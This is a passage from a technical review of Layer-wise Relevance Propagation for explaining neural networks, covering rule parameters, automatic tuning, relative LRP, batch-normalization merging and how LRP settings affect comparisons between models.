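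The same rules worked much less well for Qwen2-7B than for Qwen2-0.5B. One pair of models is not enough to conclude that size caused the difference, but it shows that rules without parameters can still work better for some models than for others. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that choosing the rules for attention more carefully could improve results further.

A second experiment compared RelP with integrated gradients at finding the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuits found by the two methods reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. Integrated gradients needed ten steps for each estimate, whereas RelP needed one backward pass.

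### Fixed conventions and untested parameters

For language models, fixed conventions have largely replaced tuning. Achtibat et al. and Rezaei Jafari et al. obtained good results with linear rules that amount to LRP-0, and Lee and Millan Arias use a gamma close to zero. The methods handle attention differently. AttnLRP divides relevance equally between attention weights and values, CP-LRP gives it all to the values, and RelP leaves the ordinary gradient unchanged. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) also proposes including relevance for token positions.

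The Mixtral results show that these conventions can alter a heatmap as much as a parameter can. Their advantage is that a researcher cannot adjust them gradually until the heatmap looks right. But "LRP with the epsilon rule" no longer fully describes a setting, because it does not specify how relevance passes through attention and normalization. Sarpong and Commey include the conservation rule among the choices a study should report, and for transformers this would have to cover every non-linear operation.

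LRP still needs tuning in vision transformers. The choice of composite more than doubled the score of ViT-B-16, and two implementations reached equal scores with very different gammas. Arras and colleagues exclude integrated gradients and SmoothGrad from their comparison partly because users have no criterion for tuning these methods when the correct explanation is unknown. The same objection applies to gamma, although removing pixels or tokens provides an imperfect criterion.

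These studies do not show whether language models would benefit from a gamma or a larger epsilon, because none of the reported comparisons varies either parameter while keeping the other rules fixed. The removal test that Achtibat and colleagues ran on Llama 2 would suit such a sweep. The sweep would have to test the attention layers separately, because epsilon and gamma performed differently in those layers of the vision transformers.

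## Tuning the parameters automatically, or removing them

Choosing LRP parameters by hand is slow, and researchers can end up picking whichever heatmap looks right. Some therefore use an optimization algorithm, which tries many settings and keeps the one with the best score. Others have designed a rule with no parameters to choose.

### Evolutionary search

A grid search becomes impractical when every layer has its own parameter. Pahde and colleagues had 1,296 combinations with six gamma values for each of four groups of layers. Six values for each of VGG-16's 16 weight layers would give about 2.8 trillion.

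*EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) instead used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which improves candidates over many rounds. Each candidate lists one alpha or one epsilon per layer. In every round, the algorithm draws 100 candidates from a Gaussian distribution, computes heatmaps with each and scores them. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates and changes its shape to make combinations that worked more likely. For example, if raising alpha in one layer helped mainly when alpha fell in the next, later candidates will tend to do both. The algorithm needs only the scores, not their gradients.

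The search ran for up to 300 rounds, or 30,000 candidates, on a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs. All layers of VGG-16 followed the same rule, either alpha-beta or epsilon, and only the parameter values differed between layers. Zhang and colleagues optimized faithfulness correlation, average sensitivity and sparseness. To compute faithfulness correlation, they hid groups of pixels and compared the resulting outputs with the relevance of the hidden pixels. Average sensitivity is how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly, so lower is better.

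The table compares the tuned rules with four other methods on the ImageNet validation set. One of them is Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.

| Method | Faithfulness | Sparseness | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.481 | 0.616 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.415 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.070 | 0.481 | 0.662 |
| LRP-0 | 0.086 | 0.492 | 1.16 |
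| Epsilon rule, tuned | 0.058 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Alpha-beta rule, tuned | 1.46 | 0.670 | 0.273 |

The tuned alpha-beta rule looks far better than LRP-0 on all three measures, but the faithfulness values of 1.46 and 2.24 are impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The code must have computed something other than the printed formula. It may have computed a covariance, which is a correlation before division by the standard deviations. A covariance grows with the relevance scores, so the search could have raised it just by increasing alpha.

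The other two measures have similar problems. Zhang and colleagues state that average sensitivity lies between 0 and 1, yet LRP-0 scores 1.16. Their printed formula for sparseness divides the sum of absolute scores by the square root of the sum of squared scores. This ratio is never below 1 and is lowest when all the relevance is on one pixel, so it cannot have produced the values in the table.

The result for the epsilon rule is also odd, because the tuned rule scored 0.058 for faithfulness and LRP-0 scored 0.086. The search allowed any epsilon above 0 and up to 1, and a tiny epsilon in every layer makes the rule practically LRP-0, so a successful search should have scored about as well as LRP-0 or better. Either the search missed a good setting, the setting it found suited only the 64 tuning images, or the two programs implement LRP differently.

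Even if the scores were correct, they would not show how much the tuning helped, because LRP-0 is the only untuned LRP setting in the comparison. Switching from LRP-0 to a uniform alpha-beta rule with standard values might have brought much of the improvement without any search. The comparison also leaves out established composites such as EpsilonPlus, the obvious alternative for someone using VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues tried to optimize composites but found them hard to tune and not consistently better than a single rule. That result is weak evidence about composites that other researchers had already developed.

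Zhang and colleagues also present heatmaps that clearly separate two classes in one photograph, such as "french loaf" and "wine bottle", and attribute the separation to the optimization. But they first subtracted a heatmap for all classes from the heatmap for each class, which removes what the classes share and makes even small differences visible. This subtraction could explain the separation without any tuning. Without the subtraction, such a separation would be surprising for a uniform alpha-beta rule, which gave nearly identical heatmaps for different classes in the experiments of Sixt and colleagues.

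### Rules learned for each image

Five years earlier, in *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2020) had automated the choice much more radically. They replaced the backward step at each activation function with a small trainable module, rather than adjusting the parameters of existing LRP rules. In the main experiments, each module had one parameter for every activation in the layer. The heatmap is still the input multiplied by a modified gradient, but the modification is learned separately for every image.

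To train the module, the method turns the heatmap into two masks, one hiding the high-scoring pixels and one hiding the low-scoring pixels, and runs the network on both masked images. The training objective improves when the class score falls with the high-scoring pixels hidden and rises with the low-scoring pixels hidden. A penalty on mask size prevents the module from hiding everything. The whole process takes about three seconds per image for VGG-16.

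On ImageNet, the learned rules did better at pixel-flipping than all the compared methods with VGG-16, ResNet-18 and Inception-V3. This is unsurprising, because the module was trained on the same image to do nearly what the test measures. With so many free parameters, the training can select any set of pixels whose removal lowers the score, whether or not the network normally relies on them.

Yang and colleagues therefore also used ROAR, a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in a dataset and retrains the network from scratch. The more important the removed pixels, the less accurate the retrained network should be. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the retrained network was 50.7% accurate when the 90% of pixels that the learned rules scored highest were removed, and 59.6% accurate when a random 90% were removed. This is better evidence because the module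 was not trained on that measure. However, ROAR evaluates a new network, so it shows which pixels contain useful information about the class, which may not be the ones the original network used.

This method also requires users to set some values by hand: the weight of the mask penalty, the position and sharpness of the masks, the learning rate and the number of training steps. Yang and colleagues report stable results within a reasonable range of these values. However, the method failed to produce meaningful heatmaps when they used an ordinary convolution as the module. They suspect that the convolution changed the gradients so much that the heatmap was no longer related to the network.

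### Settings tuned for pruning

LRP can also guide pruning, which shrinks a network by removing parts it doesn't need. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) proposed ranking a network's parts by relevance and removing the least relevant first. Pruning is also a practical way to judge an LRP setting, because a good ranking should let researchers remove many parts before accuracy falls.

*Pruning By Explaining Revisited* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for the LRP settings that give the best pruning results. The researchers divided each network into four groups of layers and chose a rule for each group. They kept epsilon at 0.000001 and gamma at 0.25, so the search compared rules rather than parameter values. They started with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to predict which settings to try next, and then ran a grid search over the promising ones.

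For the main comparison, the networks only had to distinguish three ImageNet classes. The researchers averaged the relevance of each part over ten images per class and measured accuracy after removing between 0% and 95% of the parts. The table shows the average accuracy across these removal levels. "Heatmap composite" is a setting that earlier work recommended for its faithful heatmaps.

| Parts removed | Best setting found | Epsilon everywhere | Heatmap composite | Positive-only | Integrated gradients | Random |
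|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-50, filters | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| ViT-B-16, neurons in linear layers | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| ViT-B-16, attention heads | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

For both convolutional networks in the table, the best setting was the epsilon rule in every layer. This is nearly the same as LRP-0, whose pixel heatmaps are noisy in deep networks. Hatefi and colleagues suggest that the epsilon rule works for pruning because the middle layers contain less noise, and because summing relevance over a whole filter cancels much of the remaining noise. The search found a clearly better combination only for the linear layers of the vision transformer.

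In the transformer, a setting could be good at identifying important pixels but bad at identifying important neurons, or vice versa. The composite that Achtibat and colleagues had selected for heatmaps by removing pixels was only slightly better than random at ranking attention heads for pruning. When Hatefi and colleagues used the best pruning setting to make heatmaps for about 1,000 ImageNet images, the results were noisier and less faithful than the composite's heatmaps.

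The heatmap composite for the convolutional networks is harder to interpret. Hatefi and colleagues attribute it to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, but they describe it as using the positive-only rule in the fully connected layers and the epsilon rule elsewhere. Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommend the reverse. If the experiment followed Hatefi and colleagues' description, the composite and the best setting used the same rule in all convolutional layers, which would explain their similar scores.

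The best settings first removed parts with relevance close to zero, not those with the most negative relevance. For VGG-16, this choice, which is separate from LRP, affected the result more than the rule used in any of the four groups of layers. *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi et al., 2025) extends LRP-based pruning to language models.

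### Validating a tuned setting

An optimizer keeps the parameter setting that scores highest on a chosen measure. A high score on that measure therefore mainly shows that the optimizer worked, and is not independent evidence that the heatmap describes the model.

Testing the setting on new images solves part of this problem. With 30,000 candidates and 64 photographs, some candidates will score well by luck, and their scores should fall on other images. Zhang and colleagues report results on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, so the reported scores probably do not depend much on the particular 64. But testing on new images cannot reveal a flaw in the measure, because the flaw affects those scores too.

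A parameter search can produce explanations that do well on both sparseness and average sensitivity without describing the model, because neither measures whether the relevance reflects what the network does. This is clearest for sparseness, since a program that always put all the relevance on the top left pixel would be perfectly sparse on the tuning images and on every new image. If the score on that pixel were constant, the program's average sensitivity would also be zero.

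Less extreme settings can also improve a measure without improving the heatmap. The printed formula for average sensitivity does not correct for the overall size of the scores. If epsilon absorbs 5% of the relevance at every neuron in each of 16 layers, the final scores shrink to 44% of their original size. The measured sensitivity falls by the same proportion, although the heatmap's pattern is unchanged.

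Faithfulness correlation does use the network, but it has its own parameters. For example, *VARSHAP* (2025), a paper on another attribution method, hides six features at a time, repeats this 100 times and tests two kinds of replacement value. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many pixels they hid or what they replaced them with. A search that uses only one replacement value, such as black, may find a setting that scores well with black patches but worse with blurred ones.

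A different measure is therefore a better check than new images alone. Related research on language models suggests that improvements often carry over from one measure to another, but not always. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) examines whether a model's written reasoning steps reflect how it reaches its answer. Training models on one measure of this, using preferences between pairs of outputs, improved that measure in 29 of 30 configurations. Of the 50 tests for transfer to other measures, 43 also gave statistically significant results. In one case, however, training on a measure based on paraphrasing changed a different kind of faithfulness by only 0.002, which was indistinguishable from zero. These experiments changed the models, whereas tuning LRP changes only the explanation, so the rates may not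 apply to heatmaps.

The second measure also has to differ enough from the first. Removing the most relevant pixels and removing the least relevant ones both create unnatural images, so the same weakness could inflate a setting's score on both tests. If the two measures disagree, as they often did in the parameter sweeps, the researcher still has to decide which matters more.

A practical task such as pruning avoids some of these problems because its result is useful in itself. If a network keeps its accuracy after losing 40% of its filters, the ranking of filters was good enough for that purpose, whatever the heatmaps look like. But Hatefi and colleagues show that success at pruning does not guarantee that a pixel heatmap is correct. They also don't mention using separate images for the final comparison of settings, so the advantage of the best setting may be slightly exaggerated.

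The most convincing evaluation of a tuned setting would fix the search procedure in advance, give the competing methods the same amount of tuning, and compare them all on new images with a measure that none of them was tuned on. EVO-LRP tuned its own rules on the measures in the table but describes no such tuning for the other methods.

### Relative LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru object to tuning altogether. In their view, the main problem with existing LRP rules is that users must adjust parameters or mix rules for each dataset. They trace the need for these adjustments to the division by small numbers in LRP-0, and propose relative LRP, which divides by the number of inputs instead of their sum. In the notation used here, the rule is

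R_j = (m_j / N) · Σ_k (z_jk / n_k) · R_k

where n_k is the number of inputs to neuron k, m_j is the number of neurons that j feeds, and N is the number of neurons in the layer above. In a fully connected layer m_j equals N, so the first factor is 1.

Suppose two neurons both have a relevance of 1. One receives contributions of +4, +1 and −3, which add up to 2, and the other receives +4, +1 and −4.9, which add up to 0.1. In a fully connected layer, the two rules give these scores:

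| Rule | Neuron with sum 2 | Total | Neuron with sum 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2, 0.5, −1.5 | 1 | 40, 10, −49 | 1 |
| Relative LRP | 1.33, 0.33, −1 | 0.67 | 1.33, 0.33, −1.63 | 0.03 |

LRP-0 passes on the same total relevance from both neurons, but the individual scores from the second are very large. Relative LRP keeps the scores small and passes on relevance in proportion to the input sums, so 20 times as much comes from the first neuron. In an LRP-0 heatmap, though, the weaker second neuron can have the same relevance as the first only if the output is 20 times as sensitive to its activation. LRP-0's large scores reflect this sensitivity, and relative LRP suppresses it.

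The epsilon rule has the same effect when epsilon is very large, because the share of relevance that passes from k to j is then approximately z_jk / ε. Relative LRP uses z_jk / n_k. In a fully connected layer, where all neurons have the same number of inputs, the two results differ only by a constant factor. Relative LRP therefore amounts to fixing epsilon at an extreme value, which leaves no parameter to tune.

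This choice affects the heatmap more as the network gets deeper. In relative LRP, the activation of a hidden neuron does not cancel as it does in LRP-0, so every layer gives extra weight to strongly activated neurons. In a fully connected ReLU network with 16 layers and no biases, doubling all the inputs doubles the output and the LRP-0 scores, but multiplies the relative LRP scores by 2^17, or about 131,000.

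### Is relevance conserved up to a factor?

Nyiri and Gibaru claim that relative LRP still satisfies the conservation law, except for a factor that is the same for all inputs. This claim is informative only if the factor stays the same from one image to the next, because any nonzero total relevance equals the output multiplied by some number.

In relative LRP, the ratio of the summed scores to the output can change with the input. The tutorial by Montavon and colleagues has a small network that computes the larger of two inputs. For inputs of 2 and 1.9, relative LRP gives scores of 1.33 and 1.20, which add up to 2.54. For inputs of 2 and 0, the scores are 1.33 and 0. The output is 2 in both cases, so the ratio is 1.27 in the first and 0.67 in the second.

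In the same example, relative LRP avoids the jump seen with LRP-0, as the positive-only rule does. Swapping the inputs of 2 and 1.9 only swaps their scores of 1.33 and 1.20.

The total can even have the wrong sign. For example, suppose two hidden neurons have activations of 1 and 2 and connect to the output with weights of 3 and −1. The output is 3 − 2 = 1, and relative LRP gives the neurons relevances of 1.5 and −1. If each neuron has two inputs and no bias, they pass on totals of 0.75 and −1. The heatmap then adds up to −0.25, although the output is positive.

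Rescaling a whole heatmap does not change which pixels rank highest, but scale matters when relevance from separate paths is combined, as in residual networks. Nyiri and Gibaru found that adding the scores from the skip connection and the convolutional branch without rescaling them produced visible artefacts. They therefore rescale each path so that its total relevance is the same at the beginning and end of the block.

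This rescaling is another choice of rule, even though it has no numerical parameter. It also brings back division by a sum that can be close to zero, a case Nyiri and Gibaru acknowledge as an exception. If the total has changed sign within a branch, the rescaling reverses the sign of every score in that branch.

### How relative LRP performed

In the main tests, Nyiri and Gibaru kept only the highest-scoring part of each image, blacked out the rest and measured how often the network still recognized the image. On handwritten digits with uneven backgrounds, a small convolutional network soon reached more than 95% accuracy with every LRP rule, so the test showed little difference between them. When they ranked pixels by absolute relevance instead, relative LRP needed only 5% of the pixels to exceed 98% accuracy on every digit.

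For a harder test, they trained a cat-and-dog classifier with the convolutional layers of VGG-16, using 20,000 photographs for training and 5,000 for testing. It reached 98% accuracy on the complete test images. With only the highest-scoring 15% of the input values kept, accuracy was 81% for relative LRP and 62% for the best of the other rules. Guessing would give about 50%, so the other rules had kept little useful information.

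Nyiri and Gibaru preferred keeping pixels to removing them because the shape of a removed area can influence the network. But the pixels that remain on a black background also form a shape. If a heatmap marks a cat's outline, that may be enough for the network to recognize the cat, even if the network normally relies more on fur.

The choice of competitors limits the result further. Nyiri and Gibaru write that users normally combine rules to get the best heatmaps, but they list each competitor as a single rule with one parameter value and describe no composites. Several of their example images compare relative LRP with the alpha-beta rule with both weights set to 0.5, the setting that can give inhibiting inputs positive relevance. The 19-point lead on cats and dogs therefore shows an advantage over uniform rules, but not that relative LRP would beat a standard composite.

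Nyiri and Gibaru compared relative LRP only with the alpha-beta rule because, on ResNet-50, the epsilon rule caused numerical overflow unless epsilon was above 1, and the gamma rule gave very poor heatmaps. However, Rao and colleagues obtained good localization with the gamma rule on the deeper ResNet-152, using a composite of rules and merged batch normalization. The poor heatmaps on ResNet-50 may therefore come from how Nyiri and Gibaru applied the gamma rule, including their omission of biases from the denominator, rather than from the rule itself.

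## Comparing explanations of different models

The same LRP rule with the same parameter can act differently on two networks, even if they compute the same function. So a researcher who compares heatmaps to see whether one network relies on the background more than another can't rule out an effect of the LRP setting just by using the same one for both.

### One gamma, two models

Suppose two image classifiers each consist of a single ReLU neuron without bias, and both give an image a score of 2. In model A, the object contributes +2 and two background features contribute +4 and −4. In model B, the object contributes +1.5 and the background +0.5.

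The gamma rule turns A's background contributions into 4(1 + γ) and −4, which add up to 4γ. All of A's contributions add up to 2 + 6γ, so the background's share of the relevance is 4γ / (2 + 6γ). Model B has no negative contributions, so gamma multiplies every contribution by the same factor and the background's share stays at 25%.

| Gamma | Background share, model A | Background share, model B |
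|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | 0% | 25% |
| 0.04 | 7.1% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 15.4% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 28.6% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| In the limit (positive-only) | 66.7% | 25% |

Model A looks less background-driven than model B when γ is below 0.2, and more background-driven when γ is above it. The comparison therefore gives opposite results at the common default of 0.25 and at 0.04, the value Maess and colleagues found best for their combined measure.

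LRP-0 and the positive-only rule, at opposite ends of the table, both describe A correctly. LRP-0 gives the net effect of the background, which is the right quantity for predicting how A would perform on a blank background. Removing the whole background would leave A's output at 2 but lower B's to 1.5. The positive-only rule gives the background's share of the positive evidence, which is 4 out of 6 units in A. This share better indicates that changing only part of the background could distort A's output. Removing just the +4 feature would reduce A's output to zero, whereas B would still output 1.5 without any background. The 28.6% at γ = 0.25 mixes the two quantities and has no such simple meaning.

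The γ at which the two models have equal shares depends on how much of the evidence cancels. If A's background contributions were +k and −k, it would be γ = 2 / (3k − 2). This is 2 for k = 1 and about 0.07 for k = 10, so no single γ is safe for every pair of models.

The background share also depends on how the researcher sums relevance. The shares above use signed sums, so positive and negative background relevance offset each other. If the researcher counts only positive relevance, as many localization scores do, A's background share is 66.7% at every gamma, because the rule enlarges both positive contributions by the same factor. With absolute values, it is 80% for LRP-0 and 78% at γ = 0.25. With either measure, A looks more background-driven than B at every gamma. In a deeper network, even the positive share would depend on gamma, because positive and negative relevance mix as they propagate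 through the layers. Gamma's effect also compounds with depth, so the same value can have a larger effect in a deep network than in a shallow one.

### Epsilon and the scale of the weights

The epsilon rule has a different problem. Rescaling a network's weights and biases can change how much relevance a neuron passes on, even if the network still computes the same function. With ε = 0.5, a neuron with an input sum of 2 passes on 80% of its relevance, as in the earlier example. If we multiply all weights and biases in its layer by 10 and divide the weights of the next layer by 10, the network computes exactly the same function, because a ReLU turns an input ten times as large into an output ten times as large and the two changes cancel. But the neuron's input sum is now 20, so it passes on 20/20.5, or about 98%, of its relevance.

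The rescaling can also change the heatmap's pattern. Before rescaling, a weakly driven neuron with an input sum of 0.1 passes on 17% of its relevance, and the stronger neuron passes on 4.8 times that share. After rescaling, the weak neuron passes on 67%, and the factor falls to about 1.5. The same epsilon therefore suppresses weakly driven neurons much more strongly before rescaling than after.

LRP-0 and the gamma, alpha-beta and w² rules are unaffected, because the factor of 10 appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The epsilon of 0.000001 in the libraries' presets is usually too small to matter, but the larger values used in some studies can matter. Rao and colleagues set epsilon to 0.25 in the fully connected layers of all their networks. ResNet-152 has one such layer, and the heatmap explains one output neuron, so epsilon only rescales the whole heatmap. VGG-19 has three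 such layers, so the same epsilon can also change the heatmap's pattern.

Some programs multiply epsilon by the typical size of the input sums in a layer, as the reference code for the "Tutorial" composite does. This solves the problem when the whole layer is rescaled, but not when single neurons are. Suppose two neurons both have an input sum of 2, and epsilon is a quarter of the root mean square of the sums. Both neurons pass on 80% of their relevance. If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the function is again unchanged, but the root mean square rises to 14.2 and epsilon to 3.6. The first neuron now passes on 85% and the second only 36%.

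### Implementation invariance

An explanation method is implementation invariant if it gives the same heatmap for any two networks that compute the same function. Gradient times input has this property because the gradient depends only on the function. In ReLU networks, LRP-0 is equivalent to gradient times input if the denominator includes the bias, so it is also implementation invariant. The epsilon rule is not, as the rescaling example shows.

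Rao and colleagues show that the positive-only rule also lacks this property. They started from the network in which each of four photographs has its own classification head, so the other three cannot affect its score. Before the first classification layer, they inserted a linear layer that passes on the original activations and has two extra neurons. One sums the activations from the three disconnected photographs, and the other computes the negative of that sum. Their contributions to the next layer cancel, so the network's outputs don't change. However, the positive-only rule ignores the negative contribution and sends almost all the relevance through the other extra neuron to photographs that cannot influence the score.

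This is model A with more cancellation. If the connected photograph contributes +2 and the extra neurons contribute +100 and −100, the disconnected photographs receive 98% of the relevance with the positive-only rule, 91% with the generalized gamma rule at γ = 0.25, and none with LRP-0. Rao and colleagues built the network to make the rule fail, so the example does not show how often ordinary training produces such large cancelling contributions. But it does show that relevance on a region does not prove that the region affects the output.

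Sarpong and Commey list LRP as implementation invariant under "standard rules", and add in an appendix that the network must have no biases. This is true of LRP-0 but not of the positive-only rule, which most software presets use. The counterexample for the positive-only rule does not depend on biases.

### Merging batch normalization

Batch normalization is the most common source of such differences in practice. During training, it rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch. Once the network is trained, it subtracts a fixed mean, divides by a fixed standard deviation, multiplies by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Together these steps are a linear operation, so canonization can merge them into the adjacent convolution.

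Merging batch normalization into the preceding convolution can reverse a heatmap. Suppose the convolution receives contributions of +1 and −3 from two inputs, and batch normalization multiplies their sum of −2 by −1, giving an activation of 2. Let its relevance also be 2. If batch normalization is a separate layer that passes relevance on unchanged, the positive-only rule assigns all of it to the first input, the only one with a positive contribution. After merging, the contributions are −1 and +3, so the second input receives all the relevance. The merged version makes more sense here because the second input raised the final activation.

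VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet apply batch normalization directly after a convolution, so the normalization is simple to merge into that convolution. In DenseNet, each block receives the outputs of several earlier blocks, normalizes them, applies a ReLU and then a convolution. Pahde and colleagues therefore swap the normalization and the ReLU and merge the normalization into the convolution that follows. The swap requires a new activation function with a threshold.

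For example, suppose the normalization subtracts 1.5. Inputs of 3 and 1 become 1.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns these into 1.5 and 0. In the rewritten network, the new activation function leaves the 3 unchanged and raises the 1 to the threshold of 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 then gives the same results as before. But the inactive neuron now has an activation of 1.5 instead of 0, so LRP can assign it relevance that it could not have received in the original network. Canonization is thus a choice about how to write the function, and the choice can favour some heatmaps over others. (For channels with a negative normalization weight, the paper prints the condition for an active neuron as x < −z, where z is the threshold. The two versions agree only if it is x < z.)

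Pahde and colleagues compared the original and canonized versions of four ImageNet classifiers, using up to 640 images from each of 50 classes. Both composites in the table use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the listed alpha and beta in the convolutions. Each cell gives the score before and after canonization, and higher is better:

| Network | Faithfulness, α = 2, β = 1 | Relevance in the object's box, α = 2, β = 1 | Relevance in the object's box, α = 1, β = 0 |
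|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.69 → 0.79 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.71 → 0.77 |

For the composite with α = 2 and β = 1, canonization raised faithfulness from 0.25 to 0.33 on DenseNet-121 but lowered it from 0.29 to 0.20 on EfficientNet-B0. Pahde and colleagues conclude that this composite does not suit EfficientNets. Before canonization, however, it was slightly more faithful on EfficientNet-B0 than the composite with α = 1 and β = 0 (0.29 against 0.28), so their conclusion applies to the composite combined with the canonized network.

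The columns for relevance in the box matter more for comparing models, because someone might use them to decide whether EfficientNet-B0 or DenseNet-121 relies more on the object. With α = 2 and β = 1, EfficientNet-B0 has the higher value before canonization and DenseNet-121 does afterwards. With α = 1 and β = 0, DenseNet-121 has the higher value before and EfficientNet-B0 does afterwards, though by only 0.02 each time. The networks and images were the same, so the reversals come entirely from how the researchers rewrote the networks and applied LRP.

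The evidence favours canonizing DenseNet-121, which improved faithfulness, relevance in the box and robustness with both composites. Without it, the heatmaps often concentrated on small groups of pixels. Merging batch normalization in every network is therefore a reasonable default, but it does not guarantee that two networks are treated equally. It would not remove the linear layer that Rao and colleagues inserted, because that layer is not batch normalization. Merging all consecutive linear layers would remove it. However, the same failure occurs when two ordinary ReLU neurons compute the same sum and feed the next layer with opposite weights, and merging linear layers would not remove those neurons.

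### One fixed setting

The simplest protocol is to choose one setting in advance and use it for every model. This prevents the researcher from adjusting the setting until the heatmaps show the expected difference. The protocol works best for networks with the same architecture, because the rules then apply to corresponding layers.

Beylier and colleagues followed this protocol in their study of game-playing agents. They trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms, all with the same network architecture. For each game, they computed heatmaps for the same 50 inputs and added up the relevance on labelled objects such as the ball, the paddle and the bricks. To compute the heatmaps, they first used LRP to pass the output's relevance to the last hidden layer. They then kept the neurons that held 90% of it, made a separate heatmap for each one, and weighted the heatmaps by the neurons'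 relevance.

They then tested whether the resulting profiles differed more between algorithms than between agents trained with the same algorithm. The test statistic, which is 0 if the groups do not differ and 1 if they are completely separate, ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across four Atari games. The reported p-value was 0.01 in each game, the lowest possible with 99 random permutations.

Several features of this design reduce the problems described above. The alpha-beta and w² rules do not depend on the scale of the weights, so the comparison does not favor an algorithm that produces larger weights. Because the inputs are fixed, a change in an agent's profile during training comes from its weights. Comparing several agents per algorithm shows how much profiles vary by chance. But all the Atari heatmaps used α = 1 and β = 0, which hides negative contributions. The researchers repeated the analysis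 with gradients, SmoothGrad and a method that alters parts of the image, but not with other LRP parameters. The main differences between the algorithms remained, which is stronger evidence for those differences than a small change in alpha could have provided.

"The same setting" is harder to define when architectures differ. For the networks in the table, Pahde and colleagues needed extra code to make LRP handle skip connections and a special rule for the gates in EfficientNet, while VGG-16 needs neither. An earlier LRP study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, which Beylier and colleagues build on, related attention in the game Breakout to network depth. Comparing networks of different depths also changes the number of layers in which the rule acts.

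### Tuning a setting for each model

A researcher could instead tune LRP separately for each model, for example by pixel-flipping, because a setting that works well for one network may produce a poor heatmap for another. We learn little about the networks by comparing a good heatmap with a poor one. Tuning also avoids the assumption that γ = 0.25 has the same effect in every model.

The drawback of tuning each model separately is that the heatmaps then differ in both model and setting. Suppose two research groups explain identical copies of model A but tune on slightly different images, and one chooses γ = 0.1 while the other chooses γ = 0.25. They would report background shares of 15% and 29%, respectively, for the same model. This is a realistic risk because the parameter sweeps found broad ranges of settings with nearly equal scores, so small differences in the data can determine which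 setting scores highest. A high score on the measure used for tuning cannot validate the result either, for the reasons given in the discussion of automatic search.

Tuning suits a narrower question, such as which of two networks allows the more faithful heatmap under equal tuning effort. To compare what the networks rely on, a researcher would need a tuning target that means the same for both. Pahde and colleagues suggest searching for LRP settings that imitate a method requiring more computation, such as SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. If each model's setting had to reproduce the same well-defined quantity, different gammas would be less of a problem. The comparison would then depend on the assumptions of the imitated method, including what replaces a missing feature.

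### Sweeping the settings

A third option is to repeat the comparison over a range of settings and report whether the conclusion holds. For models A and B, one would report that A has the lower background share below γ = 0.2 and the higher one above it. This is more useful than either result alone because such a reversal suggests that the background evidence largely cancels out. If a model C has contributions of +1 from the object and +1 from the background, its background share is 50% at every γ, so the choice of γ does not affect the conclusion that C relies more on the background than B does.

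The closest published example is the gamma sweep by Rao and colleagues, who found the same useful range of gamma for VGG-19 and ResNet-152. But they aimed to compare settings. A sweep for comparing models would check whether the difference between VGG-19 and ResNet-152 keeps its sign as gamma changes.

Such a sweep is practical because LRP needs only one backward pass per heatmap. Six values of gamma, two rules for the first layer, and networks with and without merged batch normalization make 24 heatmaps per image and model. Comparing signed, positive and absolute sums requires no further passes. The range should include LRP-0 and the positive-only rule, since their results are the easiest to interpret. LRP-0 heatmaps of deep networks have pixel-level noise, but summing the signed relevance over a whole region cancels some of it.

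Researchers should choose the range of settings in advance, because otherwise they could narrow it until the conclusion looks stable. A sweep can reveal that a conclusion depends on the setting, but agreement across the sweep does not prove that the conclusion is true. If 20 of 24 settings agree, this does not make the conclusion 83% likely, because neighbouring settings give similar heatmaps and all LRP rules share some weaknesses.

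When a sweep gives mixed results, it helps to find where in the network the disagreement begins. Rao and colleagues computed heatmaps at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of seven networks. Several methods that disagreed at the input localized about equally well at the last convolutional layer. If two models differ at that layer under every LRP setting, but differ at the input only under some, the rules in the lower layers probably cause the instability. The result at the upper layer is then more reliable, although it explains only the last part of each network and cannot show fine detail.

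### Scaling and colouring the heatmaps

Two heatmaps with identical relevance scores can look different if the scores are converted into colours differently. Tětková and colleagues plotted one LRP heatmap in four ways, dividing its scores by the maximum or the 99th percentile of either that heatmap or a whole set. If each heatmap is divided by its own maximum, its strongest pixel always gets the darkest colour, even if that pixel's relevance is tiny compared with the relevance in other images. They therefore use the 99th percentile over the whole set, which also limits the influence of outliers. However, one percent of a 224 × 224 heatmap is about 500 pixels, so differences among the strongest pixels may no longer be visible.

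They recommend a shared scale for different images explained by the same method. A shared scale can mislead when comparing models, because relevance starts from the model's output. Multiplying the weights and biases of a network's last layer by ten leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged but makes the LRP-0 scores ten times as large. On a shared colour scale, the original network's heatmap would look almost blank next to the rescaled network's.

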